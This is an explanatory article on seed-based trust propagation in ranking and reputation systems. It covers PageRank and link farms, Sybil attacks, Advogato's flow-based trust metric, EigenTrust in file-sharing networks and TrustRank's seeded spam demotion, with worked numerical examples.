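# Seed-based trust propagation in web ranking and reputation systems

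## Ranking pages by their links, and how the ranking was gamed (1998–2002)

Seed-based trust propagation is a family of methods for ranking the members of a large network when people have time to check only a few of them. Reviewers examine and accept a small number of members by hand, called seeds. A program then passes trust from the seeds along the network's connections, giving every other member a score that depends on how strongly the seeds connect to it. Engineers have used these methods to demote spam in web search, choose partners in file-sharing networks and find fake accounts on social networks, and researchers have begun to try them on AI models.

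In this kind of network, the nodes may be pages, sites, people or AI models, and each one-way link means that one node points to another or vouches for it. The program gives each node a trust score and ranks the nodes by it. The score is not the probability that the node is good.

Many of these methods are variations on PageRank, the algorithm that Larry Page and Sergey Brin built into the first version of Google at Stanford University. PageRank in its usual form has no seeds, and spammers learnt to exploit that. The papers of 1998 already contained the fix.

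### The random surfer

In 1997, people found web pages mainly through directories kept by human editors, such as Yahoo's, or by typing words into a search engine. Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, criticized both. Editors covered popular topics well, but their lists cost a lot to build, improved slowly and could not cover every obscure subject. Search engines matched keywords and returned too many junk results. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own search page in the top ten results for its own name. Some advertisers were already trying to mislead the engines.

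Page and Brin measured quality by links instead. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), the technical report they wrote with Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, presents PageRank as a way to rate pages "objectively and mechanically". PageRank gives a link more weight when it comes from a page with a high score. Simply counting links, as academics have long counted citations, would also be mechanical, but Brin, Motwani and colleagues point out in *What can you do with a Web in your Pocket?* (1998) that one link from the Yahoo home page should outweigh several links from obscure places. Although this makes the definition of a page's score circular, a program can still compute the scores. It can start from almost any set of scores, recompute each page's score from the pages that link to it, and repeat until the scores stop changing.

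Brin and Page explained the result through an imaginary "random surfer", who reads a page, follows one of its links at random, and carries on in the same way. A page's score is the share of the time that the surfer spends there. If the surfer did nothing else, two pages that link to each other and to no other page would form a trap, which takes in score from outside and never releases any. So the surfer sometimes gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random. With probability α the surfer follows a link, and with probability 1 − α the surfer jumps:

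r = αTr + (1 − α)/N

- r is the list of scores, one for each page, and the scores sum to 1.
- T is a table with one row and one column for each page. The entry in row p and column q is 1 divided by the number of links on page q if q links to p, and 0 if it does not. Multiplying r by T splits each page's score equally among the pages it links to.
- α is the decay factor, the share of a page's score that passes on at each step. The usual value is 0.85.
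- N is the number of pages, so (1 − α)/N is what every page receives from the jumps, whether or not anyone links to it.

Take three pages. A links to B and to C, B links to C, and C links to A. With α = 0.85, each page gets 0.15/3 = 0.05 from the jumps, and the formula turns into three equations:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.425 × A

C = 0.05 + 0.425 × A + 0.85 × B

The 0.425 is half of 0.85, because A has two outgoing links. Putting the second equation into the third gives C = 0.0925 + 0.78625 × A. Putting that into the first gives A = 0.128625 + 0.6683 × A, so A = 0.388, which gives B = 0.215 and C = 0.397. C ranks first, with two incoming links. A and B have one each, but A scores almost as high as C because its link comes from C, which links nowhere else.

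Nobody solves the equations for the whole web by substitution. Repeated multiplication does the job, and Brin and Page report that a medium-size workstation could rank 26 million pages in a few hours. (Readers who go back to their paper should know that it writes d for α and leaves out the division by N. At one point it also describes d as the probability of getting bored, which in the formula is 1 − d.)

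### Jumping to chosen pages

Nothing in the mathematics obliges the surfer to jump to all pages alike. Let d stand for the restart distribution, the list of probabilities with which a jump lands on each page. The general formula is then

r = αTr + (1 − α)d

Ordinary PageRank sets every entry of d to 1/N. If d is instead 1 for a single page and 0 for all others, every jump returns the surfer to that page, and the scores reflect how easily the surfer gets from there to each other page. Jeh and Widom, in *Scaling Personalized Web Search*, call the resulting scores a personalised PageRank vector and describe it as that page's view of the web. The scores for the three pages above are as follows.

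| Where the jumps land | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages equally | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |
| A only | 0.452 | 0.192 | 0.356 |
| B only | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.384 |
| C only | 0.384 | 0.163 | 0.452 |

The first row is the average of the other three. Jeh and Widom prove that, in general, mixing landing pages mixes their rankings in the same proportions, so ordinary PageRank is the average of the rankings from every page on the web. They call it a "democratic" importance. Each page has equal weight in the average, so people who put up more pages have more influence on it.

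Brin and colleagues saw in 1998 that a different choice of d could guard against cheating. In most of their tests the jumps could land on any page, but they also tried jumps to the home page of one Stanford professor. This seemed to raise the ranking of pages loosely connected with that professor. They wrote that with jumps of this type "it is nearly impossible to mislead the ranking algorithm", because a page can gain importance only if other pages give up part of theirs. Someone who creates a million pages and gets a single outside link to them has only the score from that link to divide among them. Brin and Page make the same claim for jumps to "a single page, or a group of pages".

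The argument holds for the restart Brin and colleagues had in mind, but not for the one they mostly used, in which jumps can land anywhere. With that restart, the million pages collect a million shares of the jump score before anyone has linked to them. Brin and colleagues estimated that the web had roughly 300 million pages, so a closed group of a million more would have held 1/301 of the total score. Their trial with the professor's page is not evidence either way, because they were studying personalisation and nobody was trying to cheat.

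### Free score and link farms

Suppose a spammer adds two pages, X and Y, to the three in the example. X and Y link only to each other, and no honest page links to either. If jumps land on all five pages equally, X and Y score 0.2 each while B falls to 0.129, so two pages with no links from outside now outrank an honest page that has one. Under equal jumps, a closed group of k pages out of N always holds k/N of the total score, so with seven pages instead of two the spammer would hold 70 per cent. If jumps land only on A, X and Y score 0, as would any similar pages the spammer added, because no path leads to them from A.

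A link farm is a group of pages built to link to one another and raise the score of a target page. In *Ranking the Web Frontier*, Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin (2004) report finding such farms while testing ranking methods on a large crawl at IBM's Almaden research centre. When they ranked 100 million pages with uniform jumps, 11 of the top 20 were pornographic. All 11 appeared to have got there by the same technique. A spammer creates many addresses that all link to a single page, which gathers the score that each address receives from the jumps. The links can also pass through a tree of pages, so that the pages in between need only a moderate number of incoming links.

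Eiron and colleagues then let the jumps land on just two sites, Microsoft's and Yahoo's, with equal probability. This time the top 1,000 pages contained no pornography. The contrast is large, but they had no accepted measure of ranking quality and judged the top pages themselves. Spammers had also had years to adapt to uniform jumps, and no particular reason to collect links from the neighbourhood of those two sites. Eiron and colleagues acknowledge that the variants that did well either really helped or had not yet been attacked directly.

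The figures from Eiron and colleagues also suggest that spammers could collect more score from random jumps than the 15 per cent in the formula. A surfer at a dead end has to jump too, and many pages are dead ends, often only because the crawler has not fetched them and their links are unknown. The IBM crawler had found the addresses of 4.75 billion pages and fetched about 1.1 billion of them. They sent all the jumps through one imaginary page that distributes its score evenly, and in the ranking of 100 million pages that page had a weight of 0.82. When they ranked whole hosts (the server names in web addresses) instead of single pages, dead ends mattered less and the weight fell to 0.17.

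Ranking by host also stops spammers from gaining extra jump score by adding pages to a host, but they can still add hosts. One pornographic provider in the crawl had 1,442,013 host names under a single domain, and Eiron and colleagues could see no reason for them except to manipulate a ranking of hosts.

In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use a formula from Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli to break a link farm's total score into parts. The total equals the score from random jumps, plus the score that arrives through links from outside, minus the score lost through links to outside pages and at the farm's pages that have no outgoing links. The spammer can bring both losses to zero by choosing where the farm's links go. The score from random jumps grows with every page the spammer adds. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier,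 but the prices of domain names and hosting had since collapsed and farms were very common.

If random jumps lead only to chosen pages, a link farm no longer gets score directly from the jumps and depends on links from pages outside the farm. Spammers were also working to get such links. They posted links in blog comments, bought lapsed domains that old links still pointed to, and slipped entries past the editors of web directories, the kind of page a search engine would be inclined to choose for its jumps.

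Few counts of spam exist from this period. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina cite two samples that Dennis Fetterly and colleagues checked by hand. Spam made up 37 of 535 pages (6.9 per cent) sampled from a crawl in the summer of 2002, and 61 of 751 (8.1 per cent) from a crawl in the winter of 2002–03. The summer crawl reached about 429 million pages by following links from the Yahoo home page, so a path of links from a reputable page is weak evidence on its own that a page is not spam.

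Google's own staff treated the problem as unsolved. In September 2002, Monika Henzinger and Craig Silverstein of Google, with Motwani, set out six challenges for web search engines. John Battelle, in *The Search Papers* (2003), thought they read like a list of Google's headaches. Spam was one of the six, according to *Topical TrustRank*, a later paper on the same problem.

### Sybils, and the price of a check

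The provider with 1.4 million host names is one example of a problem that also occurs outside the web. In 2002, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* described it in peer-to-peer systems, where ordinary computers share work without a central server. Such systems often give the same task to several computers so that one bad computer cannot spoil the result, but this doesn't work if the computers are really one attacker using different names. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, a term suggested by Brian Zill, and each false identity is called a Sybil.

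Douceur proves that letting established members vouch for newcomers can fail completely as a defense. If a system accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for, attackers who hold q accepted identities can add as many more as they like. Requiring each identity to solve a hard computing puzzle does not prevent the attack either. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass for ten members, or for any number if the system does not test everyone at the same time. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under conditions that no large system could meet.

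Douceur's result on vouching, however, assumes that an identity can vouch for a thousand newcomers with the same force as for one. PageRank instead divides a page's score among its links, so a page that links to a thousand others passes a thousandth of its outgoing score to each. If the ranking also restarts at chosen pages, an attacker can create more false identities without increasing the trust that flows to them from outside. Whoever chooses those pages is still a central authority of the sort Douceur thought unavoidable, though a small one.

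A person who opens a page can often tell whether it is spam, although Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina warn that some judges define spam more broadly than others. But at one page a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, a single reviewer would have needed 2,500 years to check the 300 million pages of 1998. A program can easily read the roughly 3 billion links on those pages, though a spammer's program can create links just as easily. Later systems try to rely on a small number of human checks and use links to extend those judgments to other pages. TrustRank, for example, runs the PageRank formula with its jumps confined to sites that a person has inspected. The formula does not determine how many sites that person must inspect, or how far from an inspected site trust remains useful.

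## Starting from trusted members: Advogato (1999) and EigenTrust (2003)

Raph Levien opened Advogato, a website for free-software developers, in November 1999 while working on a doctorate at Berkeley. Members kept public diaries, posted articles and certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. A program used these certifications to determine who belonged to the community, starting from a few seed accounts that Levien had hard-coded.

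Levien built the site partly to get evidence for his method. According to Salon's *Even better than Slashdot?* (2000), reviewers kept rejecting his papers on it because he had no hard data. He claimed that the method would keep working despite widespread abuse, whereas in earlier systems "once you get a certain number of wrong certificates, the whole thing falls apart".

### Judging accounts all at once

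A trust metric is a rule that takes a network of who vouches for whom and returns the accounts to trust. The simplest one accepts any account reachable from a seed through a chain of certificates. Under that rule, a single careless certificate for an attacker's account lets the attacker get any number of accounts accepted, because the first can certify a second, the second can certify a third, and so on. Limiting the length of the chain helps little, because an attacker who gets in one step short of the limit can still certify any number of accounts.

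Stricter rules ask for several independent chains. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, worked out the best that a trust metric could do under attack in their setting, and built one that reached this limit. (A public key is a published code that people use to check a digital signature, and the difficulty is knowing whose key it is.)

The limit is low for any rule that tests each account separately. Levien explains why in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004), a draft of his thesis. Suppose the rule accepts an account that has n certifiers. An attacker who takes over those n certifiers can make them certify a false account instead of the real one. The false account then has the same position the real one had, so the rule must accept it, and the attacker can repeat this for any number of false accounts.

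Levien therefore stopped testing accounts separately. Advogato's program evaluated the whole network in one computation, distributing a limited amount of trust among the accounts. As a result, adding a certificate can cause another account to be rejected, because the newly certified account may use up trust that the other one needed.

Rationing does not remove the need for seeds. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004), a student paper from the University of California, San Diego, explains that without a seed, an attacker could copy every account and certificate, and no program could tell the real half of the network from the copy.

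### Capacity and flow

Every account on Advogato had a capacity, the largest number of units of trust that could flow into it. Capacity depended only on the account's distance from the seed, measured in certificates. Ruderman gives the capacities as 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away, 50 for those three steps away, and less for those further out. Levien made capacity fall with distance so that the program could accept a large community even if a few seeds had certified only a few people.

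An account that receives trust uses 1 unit for its own acceptance and can pass the rest to the accounts it has certified. In Levien's illustration, account A has a capacity of 9 and account B a capacity of 3. A uses 1 unit and can pass on 8. B can receive at most 3 of those, so after using 1 it can pass on at most 2.

The program models trust as flow through a network of pipes. It splits each account into an entrance and an exit. One pipe, which can carry one unit, runs from the entrance to a drain shared by the whole network. A second pipe, which can carry the account's capacity minus one, runs from the entrance to the exit. Each certificate is a pipe of unlimited size from the certifier's exit to the entrance of the certified account. The program finds the maximum flow, which is the largest amount of trust that can run from the seed to the drain, and accepts every account whose own pipe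 to the drain is full. It adds one route at a time, always the shortest available, so an account fills its own pipe to the drain before it passes any trust on, and only members can vouch for others.

Suppose an attacker tricks three members, each with a capacity of 4, into certifying false accounts. Each member can take in up to four units and uses one, which leaves at most three to pass on. At most nine units reach the attacker, so the program accepts at most nine false accounts, however many the attacker creates and however they certify one another. The actual number may be lower, because the three members may also have certified honest people, who use some of the nine units.

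The general proof, which Ruderman bases on Levien and Aiken's work, uses the same bookkeeping. It draws a line around all the honest members, including the deceived ones, with the attacker's accounts and the drain outside. Every accepted account sends one unit to the drain, so the number of accepted accounts equals the net trust that crosses the line. Each accepted honest member sends one unit across the line directly to the drain. Trust can otherwise cross only through an attack link, which is a certificate from a deceived member to an account that the attacker controls. A deceived member of capacity c can send at most c − 1 units through such links, so the number of accepted false accounts is at most the sum of c − 1 over all the deceived members. Certificates between the attacker's accounts lie outside the line and do not raise this limit.

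Advogato's capacities prevent the unlimited vouching that Douceur assumed in his proof, but they also make some members much more valuable to an attacker than others. With the site's figures, a deceived member next to the seed could let in 199 false accounts, while one three steps away could let in 49.

### A gap in the guarantee

Whether those limits protect the site depends on how hard each member is to deceive. Levien's guarantee is reassuring if members with high capacity are correspondingly hard to deceive. Ruderman doubts that they are, because someone four steps from the seed is probably not four times as hard to deceive as someone five steps away.

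Ruderman also found that an attacker can raise members' capacities during the attack. In his example, capacities fall with each step, from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and finally 1. The attacker deceives one member, y, who has a capacity of 400, and 400 members who each have a capacity of 1. If the effort of deceiving a member equals that member's capacity, the total effort is 800. Under the original capacities, the attacker could add at most 399 false accounts, because members with a capacity of 1 have nothing to pass on. But if y certifies a false account, which then certifies the 400 other deceived members, those members are two steps from y and their capacity rises to 25. The limit then becomes 400 × 24 + 399, or 9,999 false accounts.

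That many would get in only if about 10,000 units of trust reached the 400 members. At most 399 of those units can come from y. The rest would have to come through honest certifiers near the edge of the network, who could each pass on at most one unit before the attack. The damage in this example might therefore be well below 9,999. The guarantee still has a gap, because the proof limits attackers by the capacities that exist after the attack.

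Ruderman described the attack more briefly in a blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*. One reader, Matt Brubeck, objected that an attacker might win certificates only for their own accounts, in which case y would never certify the 400 honest members. Ruderman answered that y need only certify one of the attacker's accounts, which can certify the others, and Brubeck accepted this. Ruderman preferred PageRank with well-chosen seeds, for which he proved a limit based on the deceived pages' scores before the attack.

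### Advogato in use

Advogato used four accounts as seeds, Levien's own and those of three other members, according to *Advogato Trust Metric*, a pair of wiki notes signed by Levien and Luke Leighton. The program ran the computation three times, first with only Master certificates, then with Journeyer certificates added, and finally with all certificates. Each account received the highest level at which a run accepted it. Levien wrote that people who met the criteria routinely got certified within an hour of joining. In the second note, Leighton complained that certification was too easy, because a single certificate from a trusted Master was enough to make another trusted Master. He proposed requiring more than one.

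Levien reports in his draft thesis that Advogato had over 1,000 active accounts after about 18 months, with very little spam or trolling. He calls this "strong anecdotal evidence" that the method works, but the draft has no count of attempted attacks and no comparison with a similar site that lacked the method. Its section on experimental results is mostly a list of figures he still meant to add. It is also hard to know how much effort anyone put into attacking a discussion site for programmers.

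The recorded failures came from honest members. Someone opened a fake account called "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement. Ruderman reports that by December 2004, 288 members had certified it as a Master, and only three accounts had received more such certifications. The program therefore made it a Master. One of the 288 wrote that he was fairly sure the account was not Stallman's, but that he had certified it because Stallman deserved the credit. If the account had been three steps from the seed, with a capacity of 50, its owner could have brought in up to 49 more false accounts.

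Members gave certificates for many reasons besides the one Levien assumed in his mathematics. Salon's reporter, who used a Macintosh at home and Windows at work, thought the people who had certified her as an Apprentice were just being kind. Ruderman mentions pressure to rate friends too highly. The site also used certificates to decide which diaries to show each reader, so members had a reason to certify people who wrote well.

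Certified members could post to the front page without an editor. *Is Advogato Relevant?*, a post by one member, says that this made the quality of articles unpredictable but was a great way to get the word out. Limiting the number of false accounts could not ensure that real members wrote good articles. Levien's book chapter *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics* (2009) concludes that the site's metrics met their goals, but that good results require the computation's assumptions to match the way people use it.

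### Ratings from experience

A yes-or-no answer is enough to decide who may post on a front page, but not to choose between two accepted members. Advogato also relied on certificates that people had to write by hand. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) replaced the certificates with records of past dealings and used them to compute a trust score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

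Kamvar and colleagues designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, in which computers, called peers, download files directly from one another. Some peers offered decoy files that did not work or had been tampered with. EigenTrust scores peers instead of files because a malicious peer can produce an unlimited number of bad files. Kamvar and colleagues called their seeds pre-trusted peers and cited Advogato as an earlier use of the idea.

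After each download, a peer marks the file as good or bad. Its local rating of a partner is the number of good downloads minus bad ones. A malicious peer could give its friends ratings of a million, so the program changes negative ratings to zero and divides each of the others by their total. Every peer then has the same total rating to hand out. An invented example shows the effect for one peer with four partners.

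| Partner | Good downloads | Bad downloads | Local rating | Normalised rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| K | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| L | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L is a known cheat and M is a stranger, yet both end up with zero. Normalising the ratings removes their sizes too. Ratings of 80 and 20 would also give 0.8 and 0.2, so the normalised figures don't show whether J is excellent or only the better of two mediocre partners. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge both losses but accept them because normalising this way avoids rescaling all the scores after every round of the computation.

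Each peer has direct experience of only a small part of a large network, so it also asks the partners it trusts about their own partners, giving more weight to answers from those it trusts more. It can then ask their partners' partners, and so on. If every peer continues long enough, they all arrive at the same list of scores, called the principal eigenvector, which gives EigenTrust its name. Kamvar and colleagues justify the procedure by assuming that people who are honest about the files they provide are also likely to be honest in their ratings.

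The full formula adds the pre-trusted peers:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- t is the list of trust scores, one for each peer.
- C is the table of normalised ratings, with a row for each peer that gives ratings. Cᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying t by it sends each peer's score to the partners it has rated, in proportion to the ratings.
- p gives each pre-trusted peer an equal share and every other peer zero.
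- a is the share of trust that returns to the pre-trusted peers at each step.

This is the PageRank formula with a in place of 1 − α and p in place of d, except that a peer passes more of its score to the partners that have served it better instead of splitting it equally. Kamvar and colleagues require only that a be a constant less than 1, and their table of experimental settings does not list it.

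The program uses the pre-trusted peers in three ways. It starts by assigning all the trust to them, which usually makes the scores settle sooner when malicious peers are present. If a peer has no positive ratings to give, perhaps because it has just joined, the program treats it as if it had rated the pre-trusted peers. At every step, the program also returns the share a to the pre-trusted peers, so that a malicious group cannot trap trust the way closed groups of pages trapped the random surfer.

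In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores stopped changing noticeably after fewer than ten rounds. The pre-trusted peers scored above average but rarely had the highest scores, so an outsider could not easily pick them out.

### Who keeps the scores

The peers run EigenTrust's computation themselves, without a central server. In the simplest version, each peer calculates its own score from the ratings given by peers that have downloaded from it, so a dishonest peer can report any score it likes.

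Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by having other peers, called score managers, compute each peer's score. A mathematical function turns a peer's identifier, such as its internet address, into several positions in an imaginary space that the peers have divided among themselves. The peers that hold those positions become its score managers. In the paper's example, peers 2, 3 and 6 manage peer 1's score, and anyone who wants it asks all three and takes the majority answer. Peers cannot choose their own positions, so a cheat cannot arrange to manage its own score. A score manager also cannot find out whose score it is computing, which makes it hard to favour a friend.

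Kamvar and colleagues estimate that, despite the majority vote, a cooperating group with more than 40 per cent of the peers could influence the scores during the computation. Their experiments include up to 70 per cent malicious peers but assume that the scores are computed correctly. The results at the upper end therefore test the formula in conditions where the system that computes the scores might already have failed.

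When peers always downloaded from the highest scorer in a trial with 20 honest peers, one peer was on course to receive nearly all the requests it could answer. Kamvar and colleagues instead made the chance of choosing a peer proportional to its score. The busiest peer then handled 8 per cent of the downloads, and the method kept out bad files just as well. New peers start with a score of zero and would never be chosen under this rule, so 10 per cent of choices go to peers with no score, a figure Kamvar and colleagues picked from experience. A peer can also combine the network's scores with its own ratings to avoid a partner that has treated it badly but served everyone else well.

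### The simulated attacks

The standard test network had 60 ordinary honest peers and 3 pre-trusted ones. Kamvar and colleagues made the attackers strong by having each one connect to the ten best-connected peers when it joined and answer the most popular 20 per cent of requests. Honest peers made mistakes, so 5 per cent of downloads were bad even with no attackers. Each result is an average over several runs.

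In the simplest attack, malicious peers always sent bad files and gave good ratings to any other malicious peer they met. With EigenTrust running, about 10 per cent of downloads were bad. Kamvar and colleagues attributed most of these to honest peers' mistakes, though the allowance for peers with no score must also have let through some of the attackers' files.

Malicious peers then formed a ring in which each gave its whole rating to the next. With 40 per cent of the network malicious, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad when peers chose their sources at random. EigenTrust reduced that to about 10 per cent, almost the same as when the attackers worked alone. Without any pre-trusted peers, the ring greatly increased its members' scores.

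EigenTrust is best known for results like the drop from 87 to 10 per cent, but this ring was easy to defeat because its members never sent a good file. Honest peers therefore had no reason to rate them above zero, and no trust flowed into the ring.

The next attackers gained trust by behaving well some of the time. Kamvar and colleagues put 20 of them in a network with 53 honest peers, again including 3 pre-trusted ones, and varied how often they sent good files. They did the most damage when half their files were good, which made 28 per cent of all downloads bad. Sending good files was a burden for the attackers, who had to store and distribute the very material they wanted to keep off the network. In one run they provided 1,850 good files along with 5,000 bad ones. Attackers who send more bad files than good ones also eventually lose their positive ratings, because a local rating is the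 number of good files minus the number of bad ones.

Malicious peers can avoid that penalty by dividing the work. One group, the spies, sends only good files, earns honest ratings, and gives all its own ratings to a second group, which sends only bad files. Kamvar and colleagues tested this with 40 malicious peers, up to 35 of them spies, against the 63 honest ones. Attackers using spies got about 5,000 bad downloads for 400 good uploads according to one of the paper's figures, or for 500 according to another. The part-honest attackers got about 2,500 for 500 good uploads.

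That comparison is not quite fair, because the test with spies had twice as many attackers. Kamvar and colleagues still think spies would probably be the attackers' best strategy, and the way EigenTrust works supports this view. Spies supply good files, so their ratings never fall, however many cheats they recommend. EigenTrust uses a single score both for how well a peer supplies files and for how much its opinion of others counts. This assumes that peers who are honest in one are honest in the other, which is false for spies. Later researchers looked for ways to penalize peers for bad recommendations.

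Attackers might need even fewer good files than this. Kamvar and colleagues describe a mixture in which about 100 good uploads brought almost as many bad downloads as the other mixtures did. They say it had no spies, which can hardly be right, because nobody would then have sent the good files. They may have meant the next mixture on their list, which had one spy among the 40. In every mixture, EigenTrust did better than choosing sources at random.

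### Newcomers, rare harm and bad seeds

Kamvar and colleagues discuss two more attacks without simulating them. In the first, an attacker creates thousands of false identities, or Sybils, each of which sends one bad file and is then replaced by a new one. The formula gives these peers no trust, but the download rule reserves 10 per cent of choices for peers with no score, and the attacker can fill that group with Sybils. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that hardly anyone picks them, and they cannot build up a reputation. PageRank's random jumps have the same weakness, because they also give something to every new identity. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new identity require some effort, for instance by asking the user to read distorted text from an image.

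In the second attack, a peer sends the proper file 99 times and a virus the hundredth time. If all 100 downloads went to one partner, the attacker's local rating would still be 98 out of a possible 100. Kamvar and colleagues state that EigenTrust does not address this attack. They considered it a minor problem on the networks of 2003, where people mostly traded music and video, but a more serious one wherever people share programs. EigenTrust rates peers by their whole record, so it is suited to limiting harms that are frequent and individually small.

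The choice of pre-trusted peers matters more than any other setting. Kamvar and colleagues insist that none of them may belong to a malicious group. Suppose one of three pre-trusted peers is corrupt and rates only its accomplices, who rate only one another. At each step the group keeps a share 1 − a of its trust and receives a/3 from the restart. Its score settles when the trust it loses, a times its score, equals the a/3 it receives, so the group ends up with a third of all the trust in the network. This happens even without any good ratings from honest peers, whatever the value of a.

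With 100 pre-trusted peers, one corrupt member would capture only a hundredth of the trust in the same way, but someone would have to vet all 100. Kamvar and colleagues prefer to keep the number very small. They suggest using the network's designers, who have little motive to damage it, and leave the comparison of selection methods to later research.

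## TrustRank: ranking 31 million sites from 178 checked ones (2004)

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a way to find trusted seeds on the web and rank other sites from them. Kamvar and colleagues had suggested taking EigenTrust's seeds from among the designers of the network, but nobody designed the contents of the web, so its seeds must be found among millions of sites, some of which exist only to deceive search engines. For TrustRank, a program suggested candidates, a person checked them, and the program then spread trust from the accepted sites across the 31 million sites in the index of AltaVista, a search engine of the time.

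Search companies already employed people to find spam pages, which the engine then stopped fetching and dropped from its index, but this work was slow and expensive. Gyöngyi and colleagues wanted to help by using TrustRank scores to pick out pages that an expert should examine more closely. A search engine could also include the scores in its ranking to offset the boost that spammers had given their pages.

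### The oracle and approximate isolation

Gyöngyi and colleagues call the human reviewer an oracle, the computer science term for a source of answers that a program can query but cannot replace. They write O(p) = 1 if the reviewer judges page p to be good and O(p) = 0 if bad. Each judgment takes time and money, so the program can request at most L of them.

A yes-or-no answer is enough for blatant spam. Most people would condemn a page full of invisible, irrelevant text, or a page that links to thousands of hosts with names like advertisements, all of them the same machine. A group of sites that repeatedly link to one another is harder to judge, because the owners may be real partners or may have built a link farm. Volunteers met many such cases when they labelled British hosts for a public test collection. Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2006) report in *Know your Neighbors* that 10.8 per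 cent of the hosts ended up as "borderline" and that the volunteers could not classify another 5.3 per cent.

To score pages that the reviewer never sees, TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. This assumption is called approximate isolation. Spammers build pages to mislead search engines, so people who make useful pages have little reason to link to them. The isolation is only approximate because spammers can post their own links on unmoderated message boards, or trick people into linking to a honeypot, a useful-looking page that passes its trust on to spam. Spam pages often link to good pages, however, so a link to a reputable site is not evidence that the linking page is good.

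Gyöngyi and colleagues describe approximate isolation as an empirical observation, but they give no count of links from good pages to bad ones. Their own test could not have supplied a fair count, because it classed a site as reputable only if it had good content and few or no links to spam. Castillo and colleagues provide better support. They found in the British data that hosts with links between them tend to be either both spam or both not spam.

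### Three standards for a trust score

A trust function t gives each page p a score t(p) between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). Gyöngyi and colleagues define three properties that such a function might have.

- The ideal property is t(p) = Pr[O(p) = 1], which means that the score equals the probability that the reviewer would call the page good. If 100 pages each score 0.7, the reviewer would accept 70 of them.
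- The ordered property requires only that t(p) < t(q) exactly when p is less likely than q to be good, and that pages with equal scores are equally likely to be good. The numbers then mean nothing by themselves, but a search engine can sort pages by them.
- The threshold property requires a cut-off, δ, such that every page with a score above δ is good.

Gyöngyi and colleagues define the threshold property slightly inconsistently. They write that we can't infer anything about a page that scores at or below δ, but their formula, t(p) > δ ⇔ O(p) = 1, implies that every such page is bad.

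They thought the ideal property was very hard to achieve, and TrustRank does not come close. Its scores across the whole network add up to at most 1, so on a web of 31 million sites almost every score is tiny, whether the site is good or bad. The method also does not supply a value for the threshold δ. *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (2012) describes TrustRank's boundary between trusted and untrusted pages as arbitrary. TrustRank therefore has to be judged on the ordered property, by whether it puts good pages above bad ones more often than other rankings do.

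### From candidates to scores

TrustRank begins by ranking every page on how useful it would be as a seed. Trust flows from a seed along its links, so a seed is more useful if trust can reach many other pages from it. TrustRank computes this ranking by reversing every link in the network and running ordinary PageRank on the result, a method Gyöngyi and colleagues call inverse PageRank. A page ranks high if it links to many pages that in turn link to many others.

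The reviewer then examines the top L pages. The program gives each accepted page an equal share of the restart distribution d and gives every other page zero. It sets t equal to d and repeatedly applies the formula

t = αTt + (1 − α)d

with α = 0.85. Twenty rounds were enough in practice. This is the general PageRank formula with the jumps confined to the seeds, so engineers could reuse the fast programs that they had already written for PageRank. Trust weakens with distance from the seeds, because only 85 per cent of it survives each step.

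Inverse PageRank is a rule of thumb and can choose badly. Suppose pages A and B both link to the same three pages, and page C links to a page that no one else links to. With two seeds to choose, inverse PageRank picks A and B, although either one alone would reach all three pages. Finding the set of seeds that reaches the most pages is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method fast enough to solve it for a large network.

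Knowing whether highly ranked pages are good may be more useful than reaching the most pages, because people mostly look at the top of search results. Gyöngyi and colleagues therefore also considered using the pages with the highest PageRank as candidates, since such pages tend to link to one another. They compared the two methods only on artificial networks, where inverse PageRank did slightly better. On the real web, they used only inverse PageRank.

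### The seven-page example

The paper uses an example web of seven pages, where pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. The links are 1→2, 2→3, 2→4, 3→2, 4→5, 5→6, 5→7 and 6→3. Only one link, 4→5, leads from a good page to a spam page.

The reviewer may examine three pages, and inverse PageRank proposes pages 2, 4 and 5. The reviewer accepts 2 and 4 and rejects 5. Each of the two seeds then receives half of the restart share at every step, which is 0.15/2 = 0.075. Writing t1 for the score of page 1 and so on, the formula becomes seven equations:

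t1 = 0

t2 = 0.075 + 0.85 × t1 + 0.85 × t3

t3 = 0.425 × t2 + 0.85 × t6

t4 = 0.075 + 0.425 × t2

t5 = 0.85 × t4

t6 = 0.425 × t5

t7 = 0.425 × t5

As before, 0.425 is half of 0.85. Solving the equations gives the scores in the paper.

| Page | Kind | Reviewer | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Did not see it | 0 |
| 2 | Good | Accepted it as a seed | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | Did not see it | 0.12 |
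| 4 | Good | Accepted it as a seed | 0.15 |
| 5 | Spam | Rejected it | 0.13 |
| 6 | Spam | Did not see it | 0.05 |
| 7 | Spam | Did not see it | 0.05 |

The scores add up to about 0.7 instead of 1 because page 7 has no outgoing links and so doesn't pass on the trust it receives. The two seeds score highest. Page 2 scores higher than page 4 because it also has a link from page 3, which Gyöngyi and colleagues take as additional evidence that page 2 is good.

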